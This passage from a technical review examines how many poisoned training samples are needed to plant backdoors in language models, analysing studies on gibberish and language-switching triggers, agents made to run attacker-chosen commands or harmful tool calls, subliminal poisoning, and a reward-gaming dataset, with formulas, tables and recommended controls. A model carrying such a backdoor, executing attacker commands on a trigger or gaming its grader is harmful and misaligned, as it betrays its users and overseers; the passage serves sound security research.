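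The gibberish backdoor counted as successful if the trigger raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its output is, by more than 50. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500, where the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The dataset for the 13-billion-parameter model was about 22 times as large as the standard dataset for the smallest model, and about 43 times as large as the half-sized dataset also used for that model.

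The fraction of poisoned documents can't explain this pattern. The smallest model needed more than 100 poisoned documents in its standard dataset of 12 billion tokens. If a fixed fraction were necessary, the largest model would have needed more than 2,100, but 250 were enough.

That is not yet evidence that the required count is constant. All the pass-or-fail result establishes is that the count lies somewhere between 100 and 250 in every configuration. The smallest model might need 101 documents and the largest 250, which would be growth of almost 2.5 times over 22 times more data. The corresponding exponent is

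ln 2.5 / ln 22 ≈ 0.3

The next table starts from a required count between 100 and 250 and shows what different exponents would predict for the larger datasets. An exponent remains possible if its predicted range overlaps with 100 to 250.

| Exponent γ | Prediction for 22 times more data | Prediction for 4 times more data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed share) | 2,200 to 5,400 | 400 to 1,000 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 470 to 1,160 | 200 to 500 |
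| 0.3 | about 250 to 630 | 150 to 380 |
| 0 (fixed count) | 100 to 250 | 100 to 250 |

The middle column compares the smallest model with the largest. The right-hand column compares half with double data for the same model, which Souly and colleagues did at 600 million and 2 billion parameters. Both comparisons are inconsistent with the attack needing a fixed share of the data. Only the first is inconsistent with the required number of poisoned documents growing with the square root of the data. Using pass or fail alone, the second would allow an exponent as high as 0.66. The first comparison covers a wider range of data but also changes the model, whereas the second covers only a fourfold range.

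The learning curves narrow these limits. Souly and colleagues measured the backdoor throughout training and plotted it against the number of poisoned documents the model had seen so far. At the same point on this axis, models of different sizes have trained on the same amount of poison but very different amounts of clean text. If the largest model needed 2.5 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest, its curve would cross the threshold much later, for instance halfway through a 500-document run instead of a fifth of the way through. In the 500-document runs, the ranges of the three seeds overlap across all configurations during training. The agreement is looser with 250 documents.

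This makes growth near the limit of 2.5 times unlikely, but it doesn't give a precise exponent. Overlap between ranges from three seeds is a weak test of equality, and a small difference could easily go undetected. Growth of 1.5 times would mean an exponent of 0.13, and growth of 1.2 times an exponent of 0.06. Souly and colleagues could have determined how much growth the data allow by estimating each run's crossing point and its uncertainty, but they did not. A partly trained model is also an imperfect substitute for one that has finished training on a smaller dataset, because the learning rate usually changes during a run.

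The term "near-constant" in the paper's title therefore fairly describes the pretraining result over this range, but "constant" would be too strong. Even the upper limit, an exponent of 0.3, would be far from a fixed share. If a model with 13 billion parameters needs 250 documents, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would need about 410 with that exponent and about 1,350 with a fixed share.

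### Model size and data grow together

Compute-optimal training ties the amount of data to the size of the model, so a flat result could come from two effects that cancel. More clean text may dilute the poison, while a larger model may learn more from each example. If the required count depends on both the number of tokens D and the number of parameters N,

K = C·D^γ / N^δ

then raising D and N in proportion reveals only the difference γ − δ. A difference of zero fits a world without dilution, in which both exponents are zero, and equally a world in which both are 0.5. Souly and colleagues raise the possibility themselves. They cite work by Bowen and colleagues (2024), who concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, and suggest that this may offset a small dampening effect from additional clean data.

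Compute-optimal runs can't distinguish the case where γ and δ are both 0.5 from the case where both are zero, but the difference matters for small models trained well past the compute-optimal point. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters is trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 160 billion. It would need almost ten times as many poisoned documents if both exponents were 0.5, up to about 2,400 rather than 250, but still no more than 250 if both were zero.

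Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on δ in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent run an attacker-chosen command when a trigger appeared. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. As model size increased, success rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% with one kind of trigger, and from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5% with another.

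So larger models were easier to poison when nothing else in pretraining changed, as the cancelling explanation requires. This result does not prove that cancelling occurred in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues measured success after several stages of clean training, and they suspect that larger models better retain a rare association through those stages. That would be a difference in forgetting, whereas Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor during pretraining. Hu and colleagues also trained their smallest model on 167 tokens per parameter and their largest on 25, so the amount of training relative to size changed as well.

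### Varying the data with the model held fixed

The other experiments by Souly and colleagues avoid this problem by using one model at a time. In a second set of pretraining runs, they resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open family of models with published checkpoints, from the halfway point. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They trained for 300 more steps at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% and recorded the backdoor's success during training.

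Pythia trains on batches of 1,024 samples, so it takes about 6 steps to train on 300 poison samples at a poisoning rate of 5%, and almost 300 steps at 0.1%. By that point, the 0.1% run has trained on about 50 times as much new clean text as the 5% run. Even so, their success rates were similar at equal poison counts. The density of poison within each batch made some difference, but the overall rate made little.

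These runs show that clean text mixed in between the poison samples does little to weaken them, but they don't test what happens when the whole corpus grows. The model had already trained on 71,000 batches of clean text before it saw any poison, so 6 or 300 more batches hardly change the total.

Souly and colleagues took checkpoints of the same model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and trained each at the same learning rate on up to ten batches made entirely of poison. Attack success was strong at every checkpoint after four poisoned batches, even though the last checkpoint had seen four times as much clean text as the first. However, four batches contain 4,096 poison samples, and steps of 1,024 samples are too coarse to reveal a moderate difference in the number required.

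Fine-tuning makes it practical to test a much wider range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open instruction-following model, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The backdoor made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They ran five experiments for each combination of settings and compared the medians. The poison count largely determined success, and a hundredfold increase in the data made little difference. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface, although that model needed more poison. They could not explain why it needed more because OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method.

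Each dataset contained equal numbers of poison samples and examples of refusing a harmful request, and the rest was harmless instruction data. Only this harmless data grew towards 100,000, so the conclusion covers dilution by unrelated examples, not by examples that directly teach the opposite of the poison.

The most precise numbers come from a second backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, which again made the model answer in German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, the ASR passed 80% between 50 and 90 poison samples. Even if the smallest dataset needed 50 and the largest 90, the required count would have grown 1.8 times while the data grew 100 times, which gives an exponent of 0.13. This limits the exponent more tightly than the pretraining runs do, and model size cannot confound it. However, the smaller datasets had two or three runs per poison count, and the largest had a single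 run for most counts.

### What the fitted formulas add

Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas that describe their results. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of basic operations for a short expression that fits the data. For the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, it found

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

With more poison, 0.9^k shrinks towards zero, and any positive number raised to a power close to zero is close to 1. Success therefore approaches 100%. To find the required count K for a success level τ, take the logarithm of both sides:

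0.9^K = ln(1/τ) / ln(n/2)

Taking the logarithm again gives

K = ln( ln(n/2) / ln(1/τ) ) / ln(1/0.9)

The dataset size appears inside two logarithms, so its influence is very weak. For a success level of 80%, the required count is:

| Dataset size n | K with the printed base, 0.9 | K with a base of 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 53.8 |
| 10,000 | 34.6 | 58.9 |
| 100,000 | 36.8 | 62.7 |

In both columns, a hundred times more data raises the required count by about 17%. The ratio does not depend on the base, because ln(1/0.9) divides both counts and cancels. The counts themselves depend heavily on the base. The printed base gives 32 to 37 poison samples, well below the 50 to 90 observed in the experiments. Rounding may explain much of this gap, since any base from 0.85 to 0.95 would round to 0.9. Over that range, the count for 1,000 samples runs from about 20 to 65. The formula is therefore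 usable for estimating relative growth but not for choosing how many poison samples to prepare.

The 17% figure also depends on the chosen success level. It would be 25% for a level of 50% and 12% for a level of 95%. The absolute increase is the same at every level, about 5 extra samples with a base of 0.9 or 9 with a base of 0.94. Souly and colleagues mostly tested counts 10 apart, so the predicted increase is smaller than the gap between neighboring counts. Their data can rule out rapid growth, but can hardly distinguish this slow growth from none.

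For Llama, the program found a similar formula:

ASR = 0.86·n^(−0.86^k)

Under this formula, the required count rises by about 3.4 samples as the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, whatever the success level. For 80% success, it rises from roughly 30 to 34. But the formula can't give a success rate above 86%, and one model that Souly and colleagues picked at random for another test, with 100 poison samples among 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered requests. The formula describes the typical trend better than it predicts single runs with high success rates.

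The formula for Pythia leaves out dataset size altogether:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^k)

Its k appears to count whole batches of poison, since four batches would then give an ASR of 90%, consistent with the checkpoint experiment. If k counted single samples, four samples would be enough to plant the backdoor, which none of the other results support. A reader who used these constants in another setting without checking the unit could be wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

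Souly and colleagues cautiously call the formulas scaling trends rather than laws. Many different functions can fit equally well within the range they tested, and adding or removing a few results, or allowing the program other operations, could produce a different equation. The researchers also set the program to favor the simplest formula containing success, count and dataset size. The two fine-tuning formulas therefore include dataset size, n, partly because of this rule, so its presence is not independent evidence that dataset size matters. The formulas fit well within the tested range, with average errors of at most one percentage point, but that doesn't show they hold outside it.

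### A larger fine-tuning grid from 2026

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built this kind of grid for an agent that uses software tools. The planted behaviour was an extra, harmful tool call that the agent was meant to make only when a trigger was present. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the number of poison samples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign samples from 795 to 3,181. Near the boundary between failure and success, they ran four seeds per combination. They counted the backdoor as installed if its ASR was at least 90%.

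Below 750 poison samples, no run reached that level, even when those samples made up 49% of the dataset. From about 1,000, installation became common. The runs showed no steady trend when grouped by the share of poison instead. This agrees with results from Souly and colleagues for a different kind of behaviour, though the benign data covered only a fourfold range. The grid is strong evidence against the idea that success requires a fixed share of poison, but it can't rule out a mild effect of dilution.

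The poison share did matter for how the model behaved without the trigger. Among installed backdoors where poison samples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of 36 misfired on at most 2% of ordinary requests. Where poison samples were the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. The balance between poison and benign data determined whether the model learned to make the harmful call only when the trigger was present, although the poison count determined whether it learned the call at all. An experiment that recorded only the ASR would have missed this effect of the ratio.

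The required count was at least eight times as high as for the German-language backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, even though Pallakonda and colleagues trained for two passes and so doubled the exposures. They also used a stricter success level, and the model, training method and behaviour all differed. A required count that barely changes with dataset size can still vary greatly with other parts of the experimental setup.

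### Beyond the tested range

The pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues used models of at most 13 billion parameters and two simple backdoors, one that produced gibberish and one that changed the language of the output. Neither behaviour requires the model to judge the situation, and both are visible as soon as it produces text. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and whether backdoors from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In their small simulation of that training, the success rate of the German-language backdoor in Pythia fell to almost zero. The figure of 250 therefore describes models straight out of pretraining.

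The agent experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that the same number would be far too small for a harder behaviour that must survive later training. The researchers lowered the poisoning rate in steps, using their 4-billion-parameter model with the weaker of the two triggers and the stronger of two ways of writing the poison. The document counts in the table follow from their statement that the lowest rate corresponds to 2,500 documents.

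| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents | Success after all training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | about 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

When poisoned with 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that sufficed for gibberish, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. These documents averaged about 200 tokens, for a total of 500,000 poison tokens. The gibberish experiment used a similar number, 420,000, but had very different results.

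Each row comes from a single training run. With about 1,000 test prompts, 0.8% and 1.4% amount to 8 and 14 successes, so their order means little, and Hu and colleagues attribute it to noise. At the highest rate, the average over three seeds was 10.5%, about half the value for the seed in the table. All the runs also used the same corpus of 100 billion tokens, so the count and the rate are the same variable in different units, and testing more rates on that corpus could not separate them. The experiment shows that this behaviour requires a high poison count, but not whether the required count grows with the corpus. Testing that would take at least one more corpus size, with the poison count held fixed.

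For indiscriminate attacks, the rate remains the usual variable. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models how a language model's performance on clean text declines with the share ε of corrupted tokens. It defines the damage as

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

where the two P's are the perplexities, on clean text, of the poisoned model and of a matching clean one. A value of 0.05 means that poison has raised perplexity by 5%. The theory does not cover the success of backdoors, so it does not conflict with a near-constant count. Even for this kind of damage, the rate is not a complete description: in a model with 774 million parameters, the relation between ε and the damage shifted as training continued.

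## Checking what else changes the number of poisons needed

A grid of poison counts and dataset sizes estimates how the required count depends on dataset size, but only for one training recipe and one kind of clean data. Changing either can affect the required count more than changing dataset size by a factor of 100 did in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues. If either changes along with dataset size, an experimenter may mistake its effect for an effect of size.

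### Batch density, order and learning rate

Souly and colleagues tested how the arrangement of poison matters by resuming the pretraining of Pythia for 100 steps with the German-language backdoor. They varied the density of poison in the poisoned batches (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often those batches occurred (every step, every second step or every fifth). At a given density, the spacing between poisoned batches did not change the number of poison samples needed. Denser batches required more poison samples, though slightly fewer steps.

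The results suggest that the model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poison. A Pythia batch of 1,024 samples contains about 102 poison samples at a density of 10% and 512 at 50%. If only the number of poisoned steps mattered, the model would need five times as many poison samples at 50% as at 10%. If only the number of samples mattered, it would need the same number at both densities. The denser batches saved only a few steps, so the results seem closer to the first case. One plausible reason is that common training methods rescale each step, so five times as much poison in a batch doesn't produce an update five times as large.

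Souly and colleagues expect this effect to be negligible in realistic attacks, where poison samples rarely share a batch. It matters more for experimenters who concentrate the poison to save compute. The checkpoint tests described earlier used batches made entirely of poison and needed about four such batches (4,096 samples). GPT-3.5-turbo learned a similar German backdoor from 50 to 90 samples, with a batch size of 1. The models and learning rates also differ, so density may not explain the whole gap, but a count from all-poison batches is a poor guide to how many samples are needed when the poison is scattered.

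The position of the poison in the run also matters. In the Llama fine-tuning experiments, shuffled poison worked best. Poison at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 samples, but 20 were too few. The paper is inconsistent about poison at the beginning. According to the text, 20 samples were enough, but according to a figure caption, early poison was mostly ineffective. The amount of clean training after the poison may explain some of the effect of position, since clean training can erase a backdoor.

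The near-constant count also didn't hold when all the poison came last, as the attack then needed fewer poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 than in one of 10,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but suspect that the preceding clean training leaves the model in a state where the backdoor is harder to learn. Their main fine-tuning result therefore applies to poison scattered throughout the data.

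Poison placed late in training became ineffective when the learning rate fell steadily during the run. If the rate falls linearly to zero, it averages 1% of its starting value over the last 2% of training. Poison shuffled throughout the training data is learned, on average, at the mean rate of the whole run, and it worked about equally well with a constant and a falling rate.

The clearest numbers on the learning rate come from the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. OpenAI lets users multiply the learning rate but doesn't disclose its base value. With 1,000 training samples, raising the multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisons needed to exceed 80% success from 90 to 20. Because Souly and colleagues tested counts 10 apart, the true reduction could be between fourfold and ninefold. The number needed was therefore roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate raised to a power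 between 0.5 and 0.8.

Halving the learning rate for a larger dataset could then raise the required number of poisons by 40% to 70%. Under the formula fitted to the same backdoor, a hundred times more data raises that number by only about 17%. An experiment that tunes the learning rate separately for each dataset size could easily show dilution where there is none.

### What the clean data contains

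As noted earlier, Souly and colleagues enlarged the Llama fine-tuning datasets only with harmless instructions and kept the number of refusals equal to the poison count. With 100 poison samples, the three dataset sizes looked like this:

| | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison samples | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless instructions | 800 | 9,800 | 99,800 |
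| Poison as a share of all samples | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Poison as a share of harmful requests | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The overall poisoning rate fell a hundredfold, but the rate among samples relevant to the planted behaviour stayed the same. The experiment therefore can't show how 10,000 refusals would affect an attack with 100 poison samples, and a developer worried about harmful requests might well include that many refusals. More refusals could weaken the model's tendency to comply, or they could teach it more clearly that only the trigger changes the right response.

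The German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo gives some evidence on whether related clean data changes the number of poisons needed. Its clean samples were questions answered in English, and its poison samples were questions of the same kind with the trigger and a German answer. The clean data therefore showed the opposite behaviour on similar inputs, yet increasing it a hundredfold did not raise the number of poisons needed beyond the range of 50 to 90. But none of the clean samples contained the trigger, so the experiment did not test clean data that directly contradicts the poison by sometimes pairing the trigger with an English answer.

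### The lethal dose conjecture and rare triggers

The conjecture by Wang and colleagues, introduced earlier, is that no defence can withstand more than about n/m poison samples, where m is the number of clean samples that the best learner needs. It concerns clean data that is relevant to the attacked input, x. In the formal version, an attacker who knows the clean data distribution can use about n/m insertions and removals to make any learner's prediction on x no better than guessing.

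One case that Wang and colleagues prove shows that the lethal dose grows in proportion to the training set size n because the amount of clean evidence about the target input x does too. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, all equally common, and the label of one reveals nothing about the label of any other. A learner can only memorise, so it needs on the order of 1,000 samples before x is likely to be among them. A training set of 100,000 contains about 100 copies of x, and if an attacker relabels them all, no learner can recover the correct label. A training set of a million contains about 1,000 copies, so the attacker has to relabel ten times as many.

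The more general argument uses distributions instead of copies. If two distributions differ by a total variation distance of δ, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ samples to tell them apart. An attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing a share δ of it. The number of samples the learner needs is therefore inversely related to the share an attacker must change to defeat it.

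With a backdoor, x is an input that contains the trigger. If the trigger occurs in a share p of the clean data, a training set of n samples contains about pn clean examples of how to respond to it. If the trigger is a common word, this number grows with the dataset, and the memorisation example suggests that the number of poisons needed would grow too. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, pn is zero at every dataset size, so the number of poisons needed should stay nearly constant for a model that learns about the trigger only from examples containing it.

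A better learner could still infer the right response from ordinary inputs by assuming that an odd phrase changes nothing. In that case m is finite and the conjecture allows a defence whose tolerance grows with n, such as the voting defence by Levine and Feizi. To withstand 250 inserted documents, that defence needs a lead of 500 votes, and so at least 500 separately trained models. If the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in the pretraining experiments were split among them, each would get at most 520 million tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model of only 26 million parameters.

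The near-constant count doesn't conflict with the conjecture, because it comes from ordinary training rather than the best possible defence. To contradict the conjecture, someone would have to show that a fixed number of poison samples defeats every possible defence at every dataset size, for an input that a learner can get right from a fixed number of clean samples, and nobody has shown this.

Other theory also splits along these lines. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) derives a lower limit on the extra error that an attacker can cause against any learner, which grows as √(dη), where η is the share of the data the attacker controls and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many samples a class of models can fit arbitrarily. Here the attacker's power depends on a share. In contrast, *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025)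 describes earlier work on backdoors in linear classifiers in which the number of poison samples is at least of the order

((d + 1) + ln(1/δ))/ε

where d + 1 is the VC dimension of the classifiers, ε is the allowed error on triggered inputs and δ is now the probability of failure. The size of the training set doesn't appear, though the number itself can be very large. The paper goes on to prove that a single poison sample can plant a backdoor in certain simple models.

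The conjecture is also a poor guide to indiscriminate attacks because it applies to one test input at a time, and each input may require a different set of poison samples to be misclassified. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that there may be no single poisoned dataset that causes all of those inputs to be misclassified, so the conjecture can overstate what an indiscriminate attacker can do.

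The m in n/m depends on the training recipe, so n/m can change even when the dataset and its size do not. Wang and colleagues added automatic distortions of the training images, which let a classifier reach about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 with half the data. They could then train twice as many voters on the same dataset, and the number of poison samples that the defence provably withstood roughly doubled. On the German traffic signs dataset, it more than tripled.

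### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which poison hardly works without clean data, contrary to the assumption so far that clean data weakens poison or has no effect on it. Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that shows no sign of it. They instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for prompts containing a certain name. These lists, which contain no German, were the poison. For the clean data, the model wrote similar lists without the instruction, for prompts without that name. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model and asked them ordinary questions.

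Copies trained only on 5,000 poison samples never answered in German. Adding 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000 samples raised the rate of German answers to 72.0% on prompts with the name, averaged over three runs, and left it at 0% on prompts without it. Extra training doesn't explain the rise, because the rate was still zero when copies trained on the poison alone for as many steps as the largest mixture. Training on 100,000 poison samples without clean data never gave a rate above 4.0%.

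A second series of runs held the dataset at 30,000 samples and varied the poisoning rate. Success was zero with no poison, peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poison, and fell back to zero when all of it was. The exact peak is uncertain, because in an independent set of runs success at 30% averaged only 36.7% and the maximum came at 35%.

The same pattern appeared in settings that don't involve hidden signals:

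| Planted behaviour and model | Poison samples | Clean samples added | Success without them | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German replies, Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Nineteenth-century persona, Qwen3-8B | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Unpoisoned digit classes read as 7, small image classifier | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

For the persona, the poison consisted of outdated bird names, and the clean data consisted of current ones. The language model that judged the replies was lenient. When a person checked 220 replies it had counted as successes, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona, so the true success rates are probably lower.

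The image classifier shows why the choice of test inputs matters. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. Even without clean training data, the classifier almost always labelled new pictures of those digits as 7 when they had the patch, but it also labelled 83.5% of them as 7 when they didn't. Adding clean data made the error depend on the patch. The large rise in the table is for the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which never carried the patch in training, so an experimenter who tested only the digits 0 to 4 would have missed it.

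A fourth experiment used training examples in which an assistant games the criterion for grading its work, with a system prompt that asked it to. Every dataset had 970 samples. With that system prompt, 6.7% of replies to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned after training on poison alone, compared with 15.7% when 20% of the samples were poison and 4.3% for the untrained model. The effect is smaller, but every run took the same number of steps.

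The clean data has to resemble the poison. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German rate was zero. Replacing half of the lists lowered it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers to the instructions. In the 970-sample experiment, general instructions gave 9.7% and mathematics problems 6.0%, no better than poison alone. The trigger name is just as important. Without it, the German rate was zero in all nine settings tested, including some where the rate had exceeded 90% with the name.

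### A minimum that depends on the batch

The attack needs a minimum number of poison samples, however much clean data there is. With 100,000 clean lists and batches of 128 samples, Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on 400 poison samples. The average rate of German answers at the end of training was 18.0% with 500 poison samples, 32.7% with 650 and 70.0% with 1,500.

The figure of 500 is uncertain. Clarke and colleagues repeated that combination in two other tests, and the best rates across the five runs were 30%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 6%. The figure also depends on batch size. With 500 poison samples, batches of 16, 32 or 64 never produced the behaviour, while batches of 256 produced it in all three runs, though at a rate of only 2% in one of them. The boundary between failure and success lies near an average of one poison sample per batch.

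If an attack strictly required one poison sample per batch, the number needed would be the dataset size n divided by the batch size, and would grow in proportion to the dataset. The evidence is mixed. With 500 poison samples, raising the clean data from 25,000 to 200,000 lists lowered the best success rates from 10% and 24% to 0% and 2%. With 1,500, success stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists, when a batch held only 0.48 poison samples on average. The rule also doesn't hold for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, which succeeded with 90 poison samples among 100,000 and a batch size of 1, so that fewer than one batch in a thousand contained any poison.

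The main experiment also made ten passes over the data, so its 5,000 poison samples produced 50,000 exposures. When the researchers instead trained for a single pass on 50,000 different poison samples and a million clean ones, with almost the same number of steps, the success rate was 84.0%. This was similar to the 72.0% and 76.7% in two sets of runs with 5,000 samples and ten passes. In this comparison, the number of exposures predicted success better than the number of distinct samples did.

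### A regression account

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. Every poison sample has both features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger, so the poison alone can't show which of them goes with the trait. Let H be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task, and G the part it attributes to the trigger. A perfect fit to the poison needs H + G = 1. Clean samples have the task but not the trait, so they push H towards zero.

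With k poison samples and j clean ones, the model minimises

k(1 − H − G)² + (a + qj)H² + cG²

The number *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data that matches the poison in everything but the trigger and the trait. The penalties *a* and *c* keep the model close to its starting point. They have the same effect as adding *a* imaginary samples with only the task and *c* imaginary samples with only the trigger, none of which show the trait. The researchers assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*, because a whole task is a much stronger feature than a single name, and a small adjustment to a strong feature is enough to change the output.

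At the minimum, the slopes with respect to H and G are both zero, which gives

k(1 − H − G) = (a + qj)H = cG

The trait therefore divides into three parts that add up to 1: the part attributed to the task, the part attributed to the trigger, and a part that the model fails to fit. Each is inversely proportional to its own weight, a + qj, c or k. Solving for G gives

G = 1/(1 + c/k + c/(a + qj))

Take 10 poison samples, with a = 1, c = 10 and fully matching clean data (q = 1):

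| Clean samples j | Attributed to the task, H | Attributed to the trigger, G | Not fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 99 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Without clean data, the model learns to associate the trait almost entirely with the task. The test questions contain the name but no number lists, so the backdoor seems absent. Clean data that shows the task without the trait makes the task a worse predictor of the trait, so the model associates much of the trait with the trigger instead, even though it fits the poison less well than before. With unrelated clean data (q = 0), G stays at 0.08 for any j.

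The formula also produces a minimum count. With unlimited clean data, G approaches 1/(1 + c/k), which is 0.5 for 10 poison samples but only 0.17 for 2. If the behaviour appears only when G is above, say, 0.4, no amount of clean data can make 2 poison samples sufficient. In a dataset of fixed size, more poison means less contrast, so G peaks in between. For a large dataset, the best poisoning rate is

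√q/(1 + √q)

This last prediction fits the results less well. With q = 1, success would peak at 50% poison. In the German experiment it peaked at 30% to 35%, which implies a q between about 0.2 and 0.3, even though the clean and poison prompts had the same format and differed mainly in the name. For the persona, success was highest between 2% and 15% poison, which would require a q of 0.03 or less.

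Measurements inside the model are more encouraging. After training on poison alone, the internal state moved slightly towards German, by 100 units on prompts with the name and 51 on prompts without it. After training on the mixture, it moved by 600 on prompts with the name and hardly at all on the others. But the regression can't explain why enough poison works on its own. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model, needed clean data when trained on 15,000 poison samples, but with 100,000 it reached an average best rate of 76% without clean data. The formula also leaves out batches and the training method. Gemma never learned the German backdoor when trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, which adapts the size of each update. Clarke and colleagues present the regression model as a simplified hypothesis.

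### What this does to counts and rates

With Gemma, neither the number of poison samples nor the poisoning rate alone determines attack success. With 15,000 poison samples, success went from 0% without clean data to 98.7% with the most clean data tested. At a poisoning rate of 2.5%, 750 poison samples in a dataset of 30,000 gave 0% success, while 2,500 in a dataset of 100,000 gave 92% in a single run. A usable description needs separate counts of the clean samples that resemble the poison and the unrelated ones.

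These experiments cover fine-tuning of two small language models, not pretraining, and nearly always use adapters, which are small sets of added parameters trained while the original ones stay fixed. Even in fine-tuning, the effect isn't universal. Clarke and colleagues didn't find it with a dataset of risky financial advice, which made the model misaligned without any clean data. The effect is most likely where the model can associate the poison's behaviour with something other than the trigger. The gibberish and language-switching backdoors show the planted behaviour openly, and Pythia learned to switch languages from batches that contained only poison. The near-constant count for those attacks therefore stands, but it doesn't justify assuming that clean data has no effect.

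### Controls to run

Most of these factors can be checked with a few extra runs around one cell of the grid.

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Train on the poison alone, for as many steps as the full mixture | Whether the attack depends on clean data |
| Remove the trigger from all samples | Whether the behaviour really depends on the trigger |
| Keep k and n fixed, and replace unrelated clean data with data that resembles the poison | Whether the kind of clean data matters |
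| Add clean samples that contain the trigger and show normal behaviour | Whether direct contradiction raises the required count |
| Change the learning rate and the batch size, one at a time | How far the required count depends on the recipe |
| Put the same poison first, last and evenly through the run | Whether the result holds only for shuffled data |

Checking the effect of the number of training steps requires two versions of the size test. Adding clean data increases the number of steps if the number of passes over the data is fixed, but if the number of steps is fixed, the model trains on each poison sample less often. In the digit experiment, which fixed the steps at 1,500, the model trained on each poisoned picture about 38 times without the added clean data and about 8 times with 9,000 clean pictures. If both versions show the same trend, neither the extra steps nor the less frequent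 training on each poison sample can be its main cause.

The controls are most informative near the required count, because a large change can go unnoticed when the attack succeeds 100% of the time. They should also cover more than one poison count. In the German experiment with Qwen3-8B, adding clean lists raised success with 5,000 poison samples and lowered it with 500, so a control at a single count could have suggested that clean lists help the attack or that they weaken it, depending on the count chosen.

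## Defining attack success

The required count also depends on how the experimenter defines success. Researchers use the term "attack success rate" for several quantities with different denominators. For a triggerless attack on one target at a time, it is a share of trials:

ASR = (trials in which the model gives the target the attacker's label) / (all trials)

For a backdoor, it is usually a share of the inputs given to one trained model:

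ASR = (triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour) / (all triggered inputs tested)

An indiscriminate attack has no single attempt to count, so its success is the fall in accuracy on ordinary inputs:

fall in accuracy = (correct answers from the clean model − correct answers from the poisoned model) / (all test inputs)

The meaning of an attack success rate (ASR) depends on the type of attack. An ASR of 60% means that four in ten trials failed if the attack is triggerless, but for a backdoor it means that a single model behaved normally on four in ten triggered inputs. A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous unless the paper gives the accuracy before and after. A drop from 92% to 82% can be reported as a loss of 10 percentage points, a relative loss of 11%, or an increase in the error rate from 8% to 18%.

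The attack type does not fully determine the denominator of the success rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues scored backdoors by trials too in their benchmark, testing one image with the trigger patch in each of 100 trials. If the images are chosen at random, the expected success rate is the same as when many triggered images are tested in every model. But this method averages over many models, whereas testing 1,000 images in one model gives a precise rate for that model alone.

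### Which inputs belong in the denominator

Suppose a poisoned classifier has ten classes, and the experimenter adds the trigger to 1,000 test images, 100 from each class. The model assigns 550 of them to the target class, including 95 of the 100 that belong there. The table compares this model with an unpoisoned one that also classifies 95 of those 100 correctly and misclassifies 18 of the other 900 as the target class.

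| Images counted | Poisoned model | Unpoisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
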